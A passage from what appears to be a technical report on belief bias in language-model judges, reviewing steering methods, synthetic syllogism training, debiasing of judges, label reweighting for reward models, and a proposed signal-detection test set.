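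This vector may not represent sound reasoning. It should point towards correct answers, but Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 7B did best when the researchers subtracted it. Adding the vector generally improved accuracy on invalid arguments, and subtracting it improved accuracy on valid ones. So it probably controls, at least partly, how readily a model labels an argument valid. If so, it would do little for a judge that compares two answers.

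A fixed steering vector didn't help Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen 2.5 3B when the prompt had no worked examples. For these models, Valentino and colleagues developed K-CAST, which chooses the steering direction separately for each argument. It compares the model's current activation with stored activations from training arguments and checks whether most of the closest matches were valid. If so, it steers in the direction that helps on valid arguments, and otherwise in the opposite direction. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6%, and its content effect fell from 17.5 to 4.0. Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy didn't change, but its content effect fell from 7.1 to 5.2.

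But K-CAST has to predict whether the argument is valid before it steers, so it effectively pushes the model towards a classifier's verdict. That could still be useful, since the verdict is based on the model's own activations, but the classifier needs to be tested on the kind of argument the judge will read.

Maraia and colleagues instead tried to make a model process arguments written in words as if they were written in letters. They trained small networks, called Abstractors, on pairs of syllogisms, one in words ("All flowers need water") and one in letters ("All X need Y"). An Abstractor takes the model's activation on the worded version and predicts an activation suited to the abstract one. The model then processes the argument again with the prediction blended into its middle layers. The scores below combine accuracy and belief bias in the same way as before.

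| | No intervention | Chain of thought | Abstractors | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8 | 81.7 | 95.4 | 98.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.8 | 69.9 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 34.3 | 96.1 | 88.1 |

The Abstractors worked about as well as fine-tuning, and they left the model's weights unchanged. They also transferred to other languages, although they were trained only on English. The average score across six models rose from 47.8 to 85.6 in six widely used languages, and from 52.0 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

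All six steered models were more accurate on worded syllogisms than they had been on the letter versions, by 4% to 17%. Removing the influence of content can't explain this gain. The Abstractors may have learned to recognise valid arguments, because training pulled each prediction towards an abstract argument of the same validity and away from one of the opposite validity. The training data covered only 24 logical forms, and the researchers did not test any others.

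Steering also damaged factual knowledge. On a general knowledge test, accuracy fell more on subjects such as geography and biology than on formal logic and abstract algebra. A preference judge needs both factual knowledge and formal reasoning. Maraia and colleagues suggest switching the Abstractors on only for tasks that need them, which would require detecting when a question is about validity. The method also needs access to a model's activations, so a developer could use it on its own models or open ones, but not on another company's closed model.

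### Does training on made-up words help?

Training data can break the usual link between validity and truth by giving valid and invalid arguments equally believable conclusions, or by using nonsense words.

Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, expanded the 960 training examples to 23,524 with a program that generated syllogisms about real things, gibberish and symbols. The program also rephrased simple sentences, turning "All x are y" into "Every x is, without exception, a y". They then trained mDeBERTa, a small model that classifies text, and it scored 100 on the simplest subtask. It did so even without the penalties they had designed for biased errors, so the larger data set seems to have been enough.

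They credit the symbols with much of the improvement on the multilingual subtask, but the evidence is weak. In one comparison, adding symbols raised accuracy from 98.44% to 99.48%, which is about two more correct answers. In another, accuracy fell from 99.48% to 98.96%, or one fewer. Symbolic training is also not always sufficient. The best small model in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) was trained on a mixture of natural and symbolic language and scored only 27.80.

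In *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning*, Bertolazzi, Vargas Guzmán and colleagues (2026) trained small models that outperformed GPT-4o and o3-mini on syllogisms. But a classifier that handles only syllogisms can't serve as a preference judge. These studies didn't test whether adding syllogisms to a general judge's training would change how it assesses arguments in prose.

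### Can training remove a judge's biases?

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* comes closer because it trains the judges themselves. Its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 biases, including length, authority, position and a confident tone. For each bias, the researchers took 500 pairs of answers with human preference labels and usually made a change that should not affect the verdict, such as adding a citation. A strong model then checked that the better answer was still better. To separate bias from lack of ability, the benchmark counts only cases the judge got right before the change.

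The training uses the same idea, adding for each prompt a worse answer that contains a tempting but irrelevant feature. Judges that write out their verdicts learn to reject this worse answer through reinforcement learning. Judges that only give a score learn through contrastive training, which pushes the scores of good and bad answers apart. The researchers report that both methods reduced bias and largely preserved the judges' general ability.

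Belief bias is not among the benchmark's 12 biases, and the benchmark's definitions don't account for it. They count a missed fallacy as an error in ability, not a bias. But if a judge misses a fallacy when the conclusion is believable and catches the same fallacy when it isn't, lack of ability can't be the whole explanation.

The training could be adapted by making the worse answer an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. The data would also need to pair valid arguments for believable conclusions with invalid arguments for unbelievable ones, so that the judge doesn't just learn to distrust believable conclusions.

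### Can a developer correct the labels or the reward?

A developer can also keep the biased judge and change how training uses its labels. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the fitted reward gave 1.52 points for a valid argument and 2.37 for a believable conclusion.

Deleting the conflict items would remove the only evidence for how to divide the points between the two. Counting them all at half weight wouldn't help either, because the judge would still prefer the invalid answer in 70% of them.

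Giving less weight to labels that favour the answer with the more believable conclusion would work better. If each of these labels counts w times as much as other labels, the points for believability in this example fall by ln(1/w), while the points for validity stay at 1.52. With w = 0.43, the two are equal, so both answers in a conflict item get the same reward. With w = 0.2, believability is worth 0.76 points, and the reward favours the valid argument 68% of the time.

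The developer needs to know only which conclusion is more believable, and can learn this by showing a model the conclusions without the arguments. A penalty like the one proposed for sycophancy would require recognising invalid arguments, which is harder. But this weighting would also reduce the reward for true conclusions, so it is better suited to questions about whether a conclusion follows from its premises than to questions about whether it is true.

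If the reward is a weighted sum of written criteria, the developer can instead restrict the sign of each weight. A rule that sycophancy can never earn points would have prevented the positive weight that Gaebler and colleagues found with one judge. If the same rule applied to believability in the example, the best fit would give validity 2.86 points and believability none. The reward would then prefer the valid argument on 95% of conflict items, even though the labels were no better.

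Including validity as a criterion in the reward only works if the marks for validity are accurate. If the biased judge also marks validity, it may mark an invalid argument as valid because the conclusion is believable. The validity reward would then favour believable conclusions. A prover or a separately trained checker could supply the marks for arguments simple enough to translate into formal logic.

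*Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one bias can also strengthen another. Suppose a judge prefers believable conclusions, and these usually come in a confident tone. A reward model trained not to reward believability can still predict many of the judge's choices by rewarding confidence. Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining experiment reduced some biases but slightly increased others. This doesn't prove that one bias replaced another, but it is a good reason to measure several biases after correcting one.

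### A test set for judges

Finding out which of these remedies works on a judge requires a way to measure its belief bias. The following design is a suggestion, not an existing benchmark.

The set would consist of matched prompts like the penguin examples described earlier, half of them conflict items, with the answers written in ordinary prose. The judge would see every pair of answers in both orders, and the question would make clear that it is about what follows. If P₁ is the judge's accuracy when the valid answer has the more believable conclusion and P₂ its accuracy on conflict items, signal detection theory gives two separate measures:

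ability = (z(P₁) + z(P₂)) / √2

belief shift = (z(P₁) − z(P₂)) / √2

A judge with accuracies of 95% and 42% would have an ability of about 1.0 and a belief shift of about 1.3. An unbiased judge would have a belief shift near zero, whatever its ability. The main fault of the SemEval score is that it combines accuracy and bias, so one error can look like a serious bias. Reporting ability and belief shift separately would avoid this.

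The test would need far more items per group than SemEval had. If a judge's true accuracies were 95% and 90%, the gap could be measured to within about 10 percentage points with 48 items of each kind, and to within about 4 with 400. The arguments should also vary in difficulty, because strong judges may show no bias on easy ones. In the pooled human results in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (2024), people were right 90% of the time on one form of syllogism and 1% of the time on another.

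A version of the test set with made-up words would show how well the judge reasons when belief can't help or hurt. A theorem prover could check the answer key. The set should leave out arguments whose validity depends on a disputed convention, such as whether "all birds are animals" implies that birds exist. It should also include ordinary factual questions whose believable answer is correct, to check for side effects.
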